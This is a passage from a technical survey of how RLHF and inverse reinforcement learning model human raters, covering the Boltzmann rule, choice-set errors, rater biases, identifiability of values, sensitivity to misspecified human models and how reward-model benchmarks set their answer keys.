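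Jeon and colleagues also offer a reason for the exponential form. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average. Of the many probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger shortfall gives a smaller β. This is a sensible argument for the rule when nothing else is known about the person, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. It also concerns a single choice set, so using one β for every question is an extra assumption.

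### Near-duplicate options

Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. This is Luce's axiom, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It gives strange results when options are similar. If A and B are equally good responses, the rule predicts that people choose A 50% of the time. If a copy of B with a few words changed is added, the prediction for A falls to 33%, although people have no new reason to reject it.

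Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with a navigation task. They recruited 80 people online and asked them to choose a path around an obstacle. One group saw one good path on the left and one on the right, plus a bad path through the obstacle to catch people who weren't paying attention. Of the people who chose a good path, 47.5% chose the left one. The other group saw the same display with two more paths on the right, as short as the original right path and very similar to it. The Boltzmann rule predicts that the left path's share would drop to 23%, but 41% of people still chose it.

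Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each option's weight by a measure of how many options are similar to it. Their version predicts 47.5%, which is statistically consistent with the result. But only 37 people in the second group passed the attention check, so the true share could plausibly be between about 26% and 57%. The experiment is better evidence against the Boltzmann prediction than for this replacement.

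Most language-model raters see two responses at a time, so no third option can interfere. The problem arises when raters pick the best of several responses, and it is severe when people demonstrate a task, because they could have moved in countless ways, many of them nearly identical.

### Options the person never considered

The robot can also be wrong about the choice set. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger packet on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But the shopper's real choice set held only the expensive packet. They would have picked it with probability 1 under any reward function, so the purchase is no evidence of which packet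 they prefer.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds containing lava and a goal. They varied whether the robot's assumed set was too small, too large or partly overlapping with the real one, and whether the person could have picked the best option. In every case, the median loss compared with a robot that knew the real set was zero, because the error usually wasn't large enough to change what the robot did. They also prove that the average loss is zero if the person would choose the same option from either of two sets and the robot is equally likely to mistake each set for the other. Each harmful mistake is then offset by the reverse mistake, which helps by the same amount, typically by making the robot more confident of something true.

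The largest losses, however, arose when each set contained options that the other lacked and the person couldn't give the best one. These losses were about ten times the largest in the nearest other categories. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot considers available, and the robot updates toward the opposite of what the person wants. Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who considers only routes that end at the goal, since most people think of a goal as the place to finish. In their example, every such route crosses lava. The robot's set includes a route that avoids both the lava and the goal, so the robot treats that route as one the person rejected and learns a badly wrong reward function.

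This problem can arise even when a rater compares two responses on a screen, where the choice set is explicit. The rater may have read only the opening paragraph of each response, or seen only part of what the system did. The learner then treats the choice as a comparison of two complete responses, although the rater never made that comparison.

### What people compare

Even with the right choice set, the learner must know which quantity the rater is judging. Knox and colleagues' distinction between summed reward and regret makes this precise for clips of behaviour. Let V(s) be the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation s onward. When actions have predictable effects,

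regret = V(start) − (reward collected in the clip + V(end)).

An example in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* compares two clips from a task that gives a reward of −1 per step and ends at a goal. Each clip lasts two steps, so each has a summed reward of −2. The first clip moves toward the goal and has a regret of 0. The second moves away from it and has a regret of 4, counting the two wasted steps and the two needed to undo them. With β = 1, raters who judge by summed reward split evenly between the clips, while raters who judge by regret choose the first 98% of the time.

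Using 1,812 preferences from 50 participants, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicts people's answers better than summed reward does. They measured fit by the average negative log-probability of the answers, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 54% and 57% for the answers people gave, so neither model predicts individual answers well.

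In theory, regret also has the advantage that, with unlimited data on all possible clips, it identifies a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Summed reward can fail to do this. For example, adding 2 points to every step raises both clips' totals by the same amount, so the predicted preferences don't change. But each step now earns 1 point instead of costing 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

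Which of these quantities people use depends partly on how the researcher asks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports three attempts to influence this. In the first, people saw each clip's summed reward or its regret on the screen, and their answers moved toward whichever one they saw, even though they weren't told to use it. Training people to calculate one of the quantities had the same effect within the same game. In a new game, the training in summed reward still had an effect, but the training in regret didn't, perhaps because it had tired people out. Rewording the question worked for some combinations of question and preference model. None of these interventions changed the rules of the game or, presumably, what people wanted in it.

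### What raters expect of the trained system

Regret compares a clip with perfect play, including perfect play after the clip ends, which matters if the system being trained will never play perfectly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater chooses it and the trained car drives slightly imperfectly, the car may go over the edge.

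Their model keeps the Boltzmann rule but judges each action by how well it would turn out if the agent then behaved as the rater expects. They define the ideal belief as one that leads raters to give the answers that produce the best trained policy. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, relative to this ideal, the trained policy loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

in expected reward, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the loss could be as large as 100δ. The proof assumes error-free answers about single steps and a policy that stores a separate action for each situation and obeys every answer. In a neural network, a wrong answer about one situation can alter behaviour in others, and the bound doesn't cover that.

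Dandekar and colleagues then simulated a cliff world in which the agent makes a random move some fraction of the time and the rater may be wrong about that fraction. When the agent made no random moves, the average return was 7.92 with a rater who knew this and 3.47 with one who expected random moves half the time. When the agent moved at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with an accurate rater and −8.45 with one who expected no random moves. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was a noise level of 0.1, where the return was 3.11 with a rater who expected no random moves and 1.47 with an accurate one.

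The researchers also tested whether beliefs affect real people's answers. Some participants watched a simulated car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster clip and a more cautious one. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers cut this to 46 in each group. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small.

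This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. To address that, the researchers asked participants what skills the car still needed and had GPT-4 rate the replies for safety. Replies from participants who had seen the crash scored lower. That shows a change in beliefs about the car, but not that this change caused the different choices.

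### Raters with different values of β

The simplest way to represent differences in reliability under this model is to give rater j a personal parameter βⱼ while keeping one reward function for everyone, so that

P(rater j chooses A over B) = σ(βⱼ × (r(A) − r(B))).

Pooling raters who differ in β distorts the learned gaps. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1, and half the raters have β = 4 and half have β = 0.5. The first group chooses A 98% of the time and the second 62% of the time, so the pooled share is 80%. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers a gap of 1.4. If the true gap is 2, the pooled share rises only to 87% and the inferred gap to 1.9. Doubling the true gap raises the inferred gap by only about a third, so no single β can fit both comparisons. The learner still ranks A above B, but it understates large differences relative to small ones. *PEBS* (2026) describes the resulting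 reward model as one that fits an average rater and corresponds to no actual rater.

The learner can estimate the ratio between two raters' β values if both answer according to the same reward function and each gives enough answers, although the overall scale remains arbitrary. *PEBS* handles sparse data with shrinkage, a standard statistical method that pulls a rater's estimated calibration toward the group's when there is little evidence about that rater. Liu and colleagues point out that one number per rater may still be too crude, because someone can be reliable on medical questions but unreliable on poetry. Their survey includes one recent approach that lets β vary with the type of prompt and another that predicts it from the rater's background.

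Liu and colleagues also describe methods that use such estimates to decide whom to ask. The most careful rater isn't always the best choice. In the example above, when the gap is 1, a careful rater's label carries about five times as much statistical information about the gap's size as a less careful rater's. When the gap is 2, the less careful rater's label carries about nine times as much, because the careful rater almost never errs at that gap, so their label reveals little except that A is better.

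### Systematic bias

None of these refinements helps when most people err in the same direction. For any positive β, the learner assigns the higher reward to the response that most raters chose, and a smaller β only makes the inferred gap larger. If seventy raters chose A because it contains an appealing falsehood, the learner will still infer that A is better.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This judgment can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

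Horter and colleagues try to fix the problem by setting β separately for each label. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the method sets

β = σ(k × (θ − D)),

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. Labels that look biased get a β near zero and so have little influence. They tested this on a large set of questions designed to expose biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer 42% of the time before any of this training. Training on the labels with a fixed β brought it down to about 2%, whichever of four values they used. With the adjusted β it rose to 68%.

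The collapse under a fixed β follows from the mathematics. When three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, the correct answer wins only if its label has more than three times the β of the others. The language model supplies that difference. Accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training for the biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for those where it did little better than guessing. The researchers also used examples with known answers to tune k and θ and to correct the kinds of bias that the language model tended to judge backwards.

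The adjusted β also probably no longer measures rationality. The Boltzmann rule needs a β that is fixed before the person answers, but this one depends on the answer they gave. If the two possible answers have different values of β, their probabilities no longer add up to one. The method is better understood as a way of discounting suspicious labels, and it requires a judge that can spot the error more reliably than the raters did. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but they defend doing so for biases that psychologists have documented over many years. This is reasonable for the Linda problem but would be harder to justify for a political dispute.

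### Disagreement, manipulation and change

A learner that uses one reward function and one β for everyone always takes disagreement to mean that the options are close in value. Fifty raters who passionately favour A and fifty who passionately favour B produce the same inferred gap, zero, as a hundred who don't care. Giving each rater a separate β doesn't solve this, because the learner then treats a difference in values as a defect of reasoning. Suppose one of the thirty raters who chose B has settled tastes exactly opposite to everyone else's. If the learner allows negative values of β, it can fit this person perfectly with β = −1, which in Jeon and colleagues' terms describes someone who tends to pick the worse option. If it doesn't, the best fit is β = 0, and the learner ignores this person's choices.

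The model also treats the effects of manipulation as preference, and it infers a stronger preference when the manipulation is more persuasive. A falsehood that persuades 70% of raters has an inferred advantage of 0.85, while a more skilful one that persuades 90% has an advantage of 2.2. The raters' instructions can have a similar effect. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing raters how the system currently behaves so that their expectations are accurate. They warn that a developer could use this to hide the system's failures and steer the answers, so they recommend showing a representative sample of its behaviour.

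A robot can misread a choice if its grounding function ignores the person's false beliefs. Suppose someone switches off a robot because they think it is about to knock over a vase, when it was going to pass safely. The robot maps "do nothing" to the path it would really have taken, and infers that the person dislikes a harmless path. Jeon and colleagues' formalism could use the path the person expected instead, and the formalism does something like this for praise and punishment, which people tend to give relative to their expectations. But somebody has to tell the robot what the person expected, since the choice alone doesn't reveal it.

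The model also assumes that the reward function stays the same throughout data collection. Suppose a rater chooses A over B ten times in January, thinks about the question, and then chooses B over A ten times in June. The rater has clearly expressed two different views, but the fitted model assigns A and B equal reward, as it would if the rater had never had a preference.

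## How wrong can the model of the person be before the inferred values are wrong?

Developers who use the Boltzmann rule don't expect raters to follow it exactly, but they hope that a roughly correct model of people will lead to roughly correct inferred values. Theorists have tested whether it does and reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other, largely because they define "roughly correct" differently.

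Most of this theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward function from a person's behaviour rather than from comparisons. If someone always slows down near schools, the learner might infer that they value safety there. As with comparisons, the learner has to assume a link between values and behaviour. The model is misspecified when the assumed link differs from the real one.

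### Behaviour alone fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a learner that assumes nothing about how a person's values lead to their behaviour cannot infer those values at all. They model a person as a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and so contains all of the person's skills and biases. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). To make its task as easy as possible, they suppose that it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

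Even then, every reward function fits. Some planner always turns it into the observed behaviour, because a planner can ignore its input and produce the same behaviour whatever the person wants. In the running example, a 70% chance of choosing A fits all of these accounts:

- The raters value A more than B by 0.85, and they choose in the Boltzmann-rational way.
- They value B more than A by 0.85, and they tend to choose what they like less.
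- They choose A 70% of the time out of habit, whatever they value.

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't help. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Adding one short instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, turns that program into one that produces the person's behaviour. So no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

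Some absurd pairs of reward and planner come very close to that minimum. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, which implies that the person has never made a mistake. A third combines a reward of −1 for whatever the person does with a planner that always picks the worst action.

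The realistic pair is probably longer, because it must specify where people go wrong and by how much. For example, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details and separate them from people's actual tastes. This part of Armstrong and Mindermann's case is informal, and they call it a conjecture, but their second argument doesn't rely on it. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the realistic pair and make the planner treat low rewards as it used to treat high ones, the behaviour stays the same and the program is about as long, but the inferred values are the exact opposite.

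The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. This restriction seems fair, since designing a language to favour the right answer would require already knowing the answer.

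A system that acts on the values it infers would do opposite things under the two accounts, even though both predict the same choices. This answers another objection, that physics faces the same problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but this does no harm, because physicists can use either theory to make the same predictions. The ambiguity is also harmless for a learner that only predicts people's choices.

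### Stronger assumptions about people

People do work out what others want, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope a few weak ones would be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but they consider it too strong because it leaves no room for systematic bias.

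Evidence about how someone reached a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls against her opponent, Bob. She may want Bob's money and have calculated from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he is ahead. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to distinguish them by seeing whether she drew her conclusion from the cards or from Bob's manner. They would still need assumptions to interpret what they found in her brain.

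A more practical suggestion is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this by training a neural network to act as the planner. The learned planner could give better results than a wrong assumption about the person. But replacing an exact planning algorithm with an approximate one that a neural network could learn reduced accuracy by far more than learning the biases improved it. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what psychologists already know about human biases.

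### A tiny bias with a large effect

Once the learner has assumed a model, we can ask how far real people may depart from it. Let f(R) be the behaviour that the model predicts for someone with reward function R, and let g(R) be what such a person really does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call g a δ-perturbation of f if the two differ and

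d(f(R), g(R)) ≤ δ for every reward function R,

where d is some measure of distance between patterns of behaviour. With comparisons, d could be the largest difference in the share of raters who choose A. If the model's predicted share is never off by more than one percentage point, people's behaviour is a perturbation with δ = 0.01. Unlike random noise, a perturbation can lean the same way every time, so collecting more data doesn't average it out.

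Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the error in the model of the person with the KL divergence. They first prove that a tiny error in this model can make the inferred values badly wrong. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers give more reward. From a single choice close to 1, the learner infers that θ is near 1. The true θ is near 0, but the person hugely overvalues the numbers in a minute interval around that choice and otherwise follows the Boltzmann model. Narrowing the interval brings the divergence as close to zero as we like, but the learner still puts θ at the wrong end of its range.

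Their theorem extends this trick to any assumed model and any dataset, provided that the actions are continuous. It can make the distance between the inferred and true parameters at least half the greatest distance the allowed range permits. (Hong and colleagues state the factor of one half for squared distance, but their argument supports only one quarter. If the learner infers the midpoint of a range, no value in the range is more than half its width away.)

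Hong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to have such a bias, since it affects only the exact actions that appear in the data. The data would also be very unlikely. Each recorded action has the highest probability density, but the intervals are so narrow that the person would almost never choose a number inside them. A second sample from the same person would almost certainly reveal the mistake.

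### A bound on the average error

The second result is more encouraging. It requires the models to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that if we plot the log-probability of an action against the parameters, the curve bends downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Writing θ* for the true parameters and θ̂ for the inferred ones, Hong and colleagues prove that

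average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

The divergence here is between what the person does and what the model predicts they would do given their true reward function, averaged over the situations they reach.

With unlimited data, the learner chooses the θ̂ that gives the observed behaviour the highest average log-probability. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̂ to θ* lowers this average by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖². The person's true choice probabilities give an average at least as high as any setting of the model does, and their average exceeds the model's at θ* by exactly the KL divergence. So (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖² is at most the KL divergence, which is the bound.

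In a Bradley–Terry comparison where the reward gap is the only parameter, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of choosing A. The curvature is 0.25 at a gap of zero, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.0066 at a gap of 5. The factor 2/c is therefore about 19 if no gap exceeds 2, but about 300 if gaps can reach 5. The inferred gap is much more sensitive to small changes in the share of raters who choose A when nearly all of them agree. Moving that share from 50% to 51% changes the inferred gap by 0.04, while moving it from 99.3% to 98.3% changes the gap by about 0.9.

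Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity intuitively as the condition that once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Their counterexample to this natural-sounding condition is quite ordinary. In a small grid, moving up is the best first step when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Similarly, someone might drive north for either a very cheap meal or a very good one, and west for anything in the middle.

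They also bound the divergence that particular biases cause. If the person has a discount factor of γ* and the model assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*)).

The bound on the squared reward error shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but it can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. These settings roughly match one of the paper's test environments, where the squared reward error can't exceed 9.

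### Simulated players and real ones

Hong and colleagues therefore ran experiments with more natural biases. They began with three gridworlds, each 8 squares by 4. A player could aim for a distant goal worth 3 or a closer waypoint worth 1, while avoiding lava. On 30% of moves, the player slipped in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It assumed a noisily rational player, but the simulated player either underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to future rewards.

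The next experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 10,000 recorded observations. This time the simulated player misjudged the power of the engines or hadn't finished learning the game. In both environments, a small divergence led to a small reward error, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

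The last test used recordings of 10 people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a model that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. As they gradually increased the human policy's share of the mix, the inferred position became more accurate.

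This is a fairly easy test, because every step moved the model directly toward the right answer. In practice, researchers don't know the right answer, so they might improve a model's average accuracy and still leave a serious error in it. Each task also had only one unknown number, which left few ways for the inferred values to be wrong.

### Ranking policies in the right order

Skalse and Abate reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They ask whether the inferred reward function ranks policies in the right order, so they measure the distance between two reward functions by how differently the two rank policies. A distance of 0 means the two rank all policies identically, 1 means they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means they are almost unrelated. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't affect the distance.

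They prove that a model's reward error is at most e under every δ-perturbation exactly when reward functions more than e apart always produce behaviour more than δ apart. This is because if two very different reward functions lead to almost the same behaviour, a small perturbation can make a person with one look like a person with the other.

The Boltzmann model, like any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, fails this condition for every positive δ and every e below 1. Suppose A is better than B by 0.02. With β = 1, Boltzmann-rational raters choose A 50.5% of the time. If real raters choose it one percentage point less often, at 49.5%, the learner infers a gap of −0.02 and ranks B above A. However small δ is, this happens when the gap is small enough. In the running example, by contrast, more than twenty of the hundred raters would have to switch before the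 order reversed.

Excluding reward functions with small values doesn't solve the problem, because part of a reward function can be large without affecting any choice. Rewards of 100.02 and 100 are large, but the gap between them is only 0.02. Assuming a minimum gap would work better for comparisons. If every gap is at least 0.2, the model predicts that about 55% or more of raters choose the better response, so an error of up to four points can't reverse the order. But some responses are almost equally good, so the assumption won't always hold.

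When a task takes several steps, errors about discounting become dangerous too. Suppose someone can go straight home, which is worth 1, or take a two-step detour. Under one reward function, the detour gives no reward. Under another, its first step gives a reward of 180 and its second gives −200. A person with a discount factor of 0.9 values the second version at 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0, so they go straight home in both cases. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89, it values the second version at 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2, more than going straight home. Since the person behaves identically under the two reward functions, their behavior can't show which one the learner should act on.

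Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, allows failures like this. But the smaller the error, the larger the rewards in such examples have to be.

With an error of 0.01, the payments must be more than 100 times as large as the reward for going home. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance could avoid such cases, as long as the true one is kept.

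Mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes have a similar effect. For example, a person who tries to step right on a slippery floor might be equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome, while another gives −1 for the straight step and 2 for each diagonal one. Both give 1 on average, so they produce the same behaviour. But if the learner's model assumes the floor isn't slippery, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

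A wrong β, however, only rescales the rewards, so it is harmless by this measure, at least when all raters share the same β and training includes no penalty.

### Why the two analyses disagree

The bound from Hong and colleagues is compatible with these results. If the learner infers a gap of −0.02 instead of 0.02, the squared error is 0.04², or 0.0016. The KL divergence between a 49.5% share and a 50.5% share is about 0.0002, and c is about 0.25, so the bound is also about 0.0016, which is almost as tight as possible. Skalse and Abate would give the same mistake a distance of 1, the worst possible score, because it reverses the order of the options.

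Which measure is more useful depends on whether a reward gap of 0.02 is really trivial. If it is, choosing the worse response loses almost no reward. But comparisons don't fix the scale of the rewards, so the true gap could also be 2, with very unreliable raters (β = 0.01).

The analyses also differ in how they treat reward functions that fit equally well. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one function fits best, and they regard uniqueness as a separate issue from misspecification. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and the detour example works only if it is false. Skalse and Abate also point out that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity usually holds.

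Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every reward function under consideration, so one contrived counterexample invalidates it. Hong and colleagues average over the situations that a person actually reaches, so their bound is more informative about typical errors. Skalse and Abate's worst-case results matter more if a rare error could be disastrous.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

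Raters who compare two finished texts don't need to plan a route or discount future rewards, so the learner can't misjudge how they do either. Those errors are possible when people compare clips of behaviour or judge an AI agent partway through a long task. Sensitivity to small gaps applies to any comparison.

Log-concavity carries over fairly well, because the Bradley–Terry likelihood is strongly log-concave in the reward gaps when the gaps are bounded. It generally isn't log-concave in a neural network's weights, so for a large reward model it makes more sense to apply the bound to the gaps than to the weights.

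The averaging is more of a concern, because a small average error on the pairs that raters judged doesn't guarantee a small error on the unfamiliar responses that reinforcement learning can push the policy toward. Similarly, Hong and colleagues bound the error in the reward parameters rather than the loss in performance, because some new environments would greatly amplify a small error.

Several methods aim to make RLHF less dependent on the feedback model. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that converges to the right answer if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a second model that predicts preferences without assigning a reward to each response. It notes that a reward model can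 be wrong even when the Bradley–Terry formula is right. These methods can limit the damage from a wrong formula, but they can't do so when a majority favours the worse response.

### Biases that reveal more than rationality

A known bias can even help us infer a person's values. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic, averse to losses or irrational in other ways.

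In one experiment, a simulated driver had to merge into traffic, and the learner had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward function they had. The learner knew exactly how they planned, but it typically gave the true reward function a probability of only 25%, the same as guessing. When drivers planned three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. With these drivers, the typical probability rose to 50%.

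Chan and colleagues found similar effects in 20 small, randomly generated environments. With enough data, every bias except loss aversion was more informative than perfect rationality at one or more strengths. Because they compared each bias at its best strength, the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

The benefit disappears if the learner gets the bias wrong. When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. The learner then infers that they value the two rewards about equally. Knowing the type of bias often helped even when the learner misjudged the bias's strength, which suggests that an approximate psychological model could be worth having.

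### Two worlds with the same labels

Some errors cannot be detected from comparison data, however much is collected. Suppose that on some medical topic, response A is better than response B, and 70% of raters correctly choose A. In a second world, B is better, but a common misconception leads 70% of raters to choose A. The two worlds are identical on every other topic. Raters in both worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities, so a million more comparisons would not change the relative probability of the two worlds. Tampering with the labels could also make the data favour the worse response.

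The second world departs far from the Boltzmann model. If B is better by 0.85, the model predicts that 30% of raters choose A, but 70% do. The learner can't measure this departure, because calculating the prediction requires the true reward. It can only check whether some reward function fits the data, and a gap of 0.85 in favour of A fits perfectly. The bound from Hong and colleagues has the same limitation, because its divergence also depends on the true reward.

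The system can't avoid the problem by being cautious either. Suppose the better response is worth 2 more than the worse one. Always giving A loses nothing in the first world and 2 in the second. Choosing at random loses 1 on average in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss. If these topics make up 5% of all prompts, that loss averages 0.05 per prompt.

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) tries to calculate how many comparisons a learner would need to tell two such worlds apart, but the setup contains a mistake. The two worlds have opposite rewards on a set of difficult prompts, so if response A is better than response B in the first world, B is better in the second. Each label favours the better response with probability ½ + b in the first world and ½ − b in the second. A therefore wins with probability ½ + b in both, so comparisons on these prompts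 cannot tell the worlds apart.

Gaikwad derives a lower bound on the learner's loss that shrinks exponentially as the number of comparisons grows. The bound is true but misleading, because the actual loss doesn't shrink at all. The proposed remedy, which is to identify the difficult prompts, collect more labels on them and follow the majority, fails because the majority favours A in both worlds.

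The calculation does apply to weak but honest labels, which favour the better response with probability ½ + b in both worlds. If b = 0.1 and 5% of prompts are difficult, about 115 labels on difficult prompts are enough to keep the chance of a wrong majority to at most 10%. Finding that many would take about 2,300 draws.

Telling an honest majority from a reversed one requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as planted questions on the medical topic with a reliable answer key. Raters would agree with the key 70% of the time if the majority were honest and 30% of the time if it were reversed. Agreement on 14 of 20 independent answers would favour an honest majority by nearly 900 to one.

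## What does it mean to treat the raters' verdict as the truth?

Planted questions can expose a misled majority only if someone has a reliable answer key, and nobody has one for many prompts, such as those asking for a condolence letter. Researchers therefore often treat human judgement as the truth. On this assumption, a response is better because the raters prefer it, so there is no hidden value for them to misjudge.

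Researchers use human judgement as "ground truth" in three ways. It can define the goal of training, provide the correct answers for testing reward models, or, when simulated, generate the labels for an experiment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data aren't ground truth the way the labels in a mathematics dataset are. People judge under time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

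### Human judgement as the goal

Coyne quotes an example from a 2020 paper on summarising text by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues. They defined their "ground-truth task" as producing short summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments". By that definition, a hired rater who preferred a different summary from the researchers was wrong, no matter how many other people agreed with the rater.

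In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They mostly let the crowdworkers who made the comparisons decide what both words meant.

Either definition could be a poor choice, even though data could not refute it. For example, the people who set the standard may want different things from the people who will use the system.

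### Human judgement as the answer key

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with several responses, and its makers usually mark one response as correct. A reward model gets a point when it scores that response highest. The meaning of the points depends on how the makers decided which response was correct.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, avoided using people's preferences as the key because preferences are partly subjective. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and they made the key differently for each type:

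- For factual accuracy, two language models judged each response separately, and the researchers kept a label only if both agreed.
- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checked the response.
- For mathematics, majority voting produced candidate items, and the researchers checked every one.
- For safety, the researchers used written rubrics with GPT-4o and then checked every item.
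- For staying on topic, a language model altered the prompts to produce wrong responses, so nobody had to judge each one.
- For questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the researchers wrote the items themselves with some help from AI.

Some human judgement remains, since a safety rubric depends on a view about which requests a model should refuse. The factual labels have the same weakness as a human majority, since two language models that make the same mistakes will agree on wrong answers. Malik and colleagues checked a sample of these labels by hand.

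Other benchmarks rely on votes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes one called PPE, which has two separate answer keys. One comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses, and the other from problems with checkable answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports 16,038 voted pairs and 2,555 checkable prompts with 32 responses each. The two kinds of key can conflict. If seventy of our hundred raters chose A because of an appealing falsehood, a reward model that scores A higher would agree with the votes but not with the facts.

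The best possible score also depends on how many people voted on each item. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists benchmarks whose correct answers come from a single person, a majority of several people, or upvotes on social media. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of preferring response A to response B. A reward model that always picks A will match a single rater's label 70% of the time, which is the best any reward model can do. It will match the majority of three raters 78% of the time, and the majority of 101 almost always. A score of 70% could therefore be the best possible on one benchmark and well below it on another.

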